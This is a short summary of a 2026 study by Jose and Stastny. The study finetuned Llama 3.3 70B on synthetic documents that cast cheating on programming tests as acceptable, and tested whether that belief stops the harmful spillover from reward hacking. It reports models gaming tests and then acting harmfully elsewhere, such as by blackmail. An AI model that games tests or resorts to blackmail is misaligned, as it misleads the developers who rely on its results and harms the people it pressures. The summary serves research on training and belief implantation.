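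Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. Models rewarded for cheating on programming tests can start to behave harmfully in unrelated situations, for instance by resorting to blackmail. Telling the model in the training prompt that the cheating is acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by first finetuning Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present such cheating as useful to developers.

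The model passed the belief tests, including debate, but it still became more harmful after it learned to cheat. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not read the documents. The finetuned models started cheating sooner, so more practice at cheating may explain part of the increase, but it does not explain why the belief failed to prevent it.

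When documents linked cheating to particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that finetuning can predictably create a new association but does not easily override an old one. Their implanted belief was a value judgment, so the result may not extend to facts. Most knowledge edits are overrides, however, and a researcher could test them in a similar way by implanting a false fact, training the model on new material that depends on it, and checking whether the model builds on the new fact or the old one.
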